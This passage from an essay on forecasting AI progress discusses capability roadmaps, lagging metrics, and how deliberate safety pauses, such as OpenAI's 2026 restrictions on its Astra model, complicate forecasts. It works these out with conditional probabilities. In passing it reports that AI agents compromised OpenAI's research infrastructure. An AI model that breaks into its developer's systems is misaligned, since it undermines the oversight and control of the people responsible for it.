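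How serious this is depends on how much the roadmap would tell companies that they don't already know. They can test each other's models on release, so a company reveals little by announcing that it has reached a milestone, unless it also explains how it did so or which approach it expects to work next. Governments mostly need to know what AI can do and how fast that is changing, so they should be able to get most of the benefit without a published list of research priorities.

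Reports of past progress may come too late, however. METR (2026) calls acceleration in measured capabilities "intrinsically a lagging metric", because researchers can observe it only once a model has the new abilities. A government that needs two years to pass a law needs forecasts as well. Independent forecasters could supply forecasts with probabilities, which would be less likely to become targets than a single date agreed by the companies. Publishing deliberately late dates would probably not slow anyone down, since chipmakers ignored the ITRS committee's repeated forecasts of a slower pace.

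### Forecasting through deliberate delays

In 2026 AI companies began to delay some of their own work for safety reasons. On 20 July OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it further restricted work on Astra because of preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyberattack capabilities.

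The second restriction delayed work on one model while other research got more resources, so a forecaster cannot just add the length of a pause to the expected date. In the following week, the computing power OpenAI allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2%. The amount allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

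Delays of this kind also change how milestones depend on each other. Normally, if AI reaches one milestone early, a forecaster should expect the next one sooner. But OpenAI restricted Astra because it seemed so capable, and under such a policy, unexpectedly fast progress on one milestone can delay the next.

Forecasters can deal with this by giving separate probabilities for progress with and without a deliberate slowdown. Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by 2028 if nobody slows down deliberately and a 20% chance if companies or governments do. If the chance of a slowdown is 25%, the overall probability is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. If the slowdown happens and the milestone doesn't arrive in time, we can score the 50% and the 20%, but not the 60%, which applied only if there was no slowdown. A forecaster who published only the 60% could not fairly be judged right or wrong.

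The size of that 25% may soon matter more than any technical estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings at Anthropic puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but adds that the companies could choose to stop. OpenAI has said it will slow or stop developing or deploying systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard, so it could miss its March 2028 target because it kept that commitment.

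Delays also mean that a company may train a model, let its own researchers use it and release it to the public at three quite different times, though these events used to happen close together. Some models may never be released. OpenAI's goal concerns a system its researchers can use, so a forecaster who waits for a public release could record the wrong date or miss the milestone.
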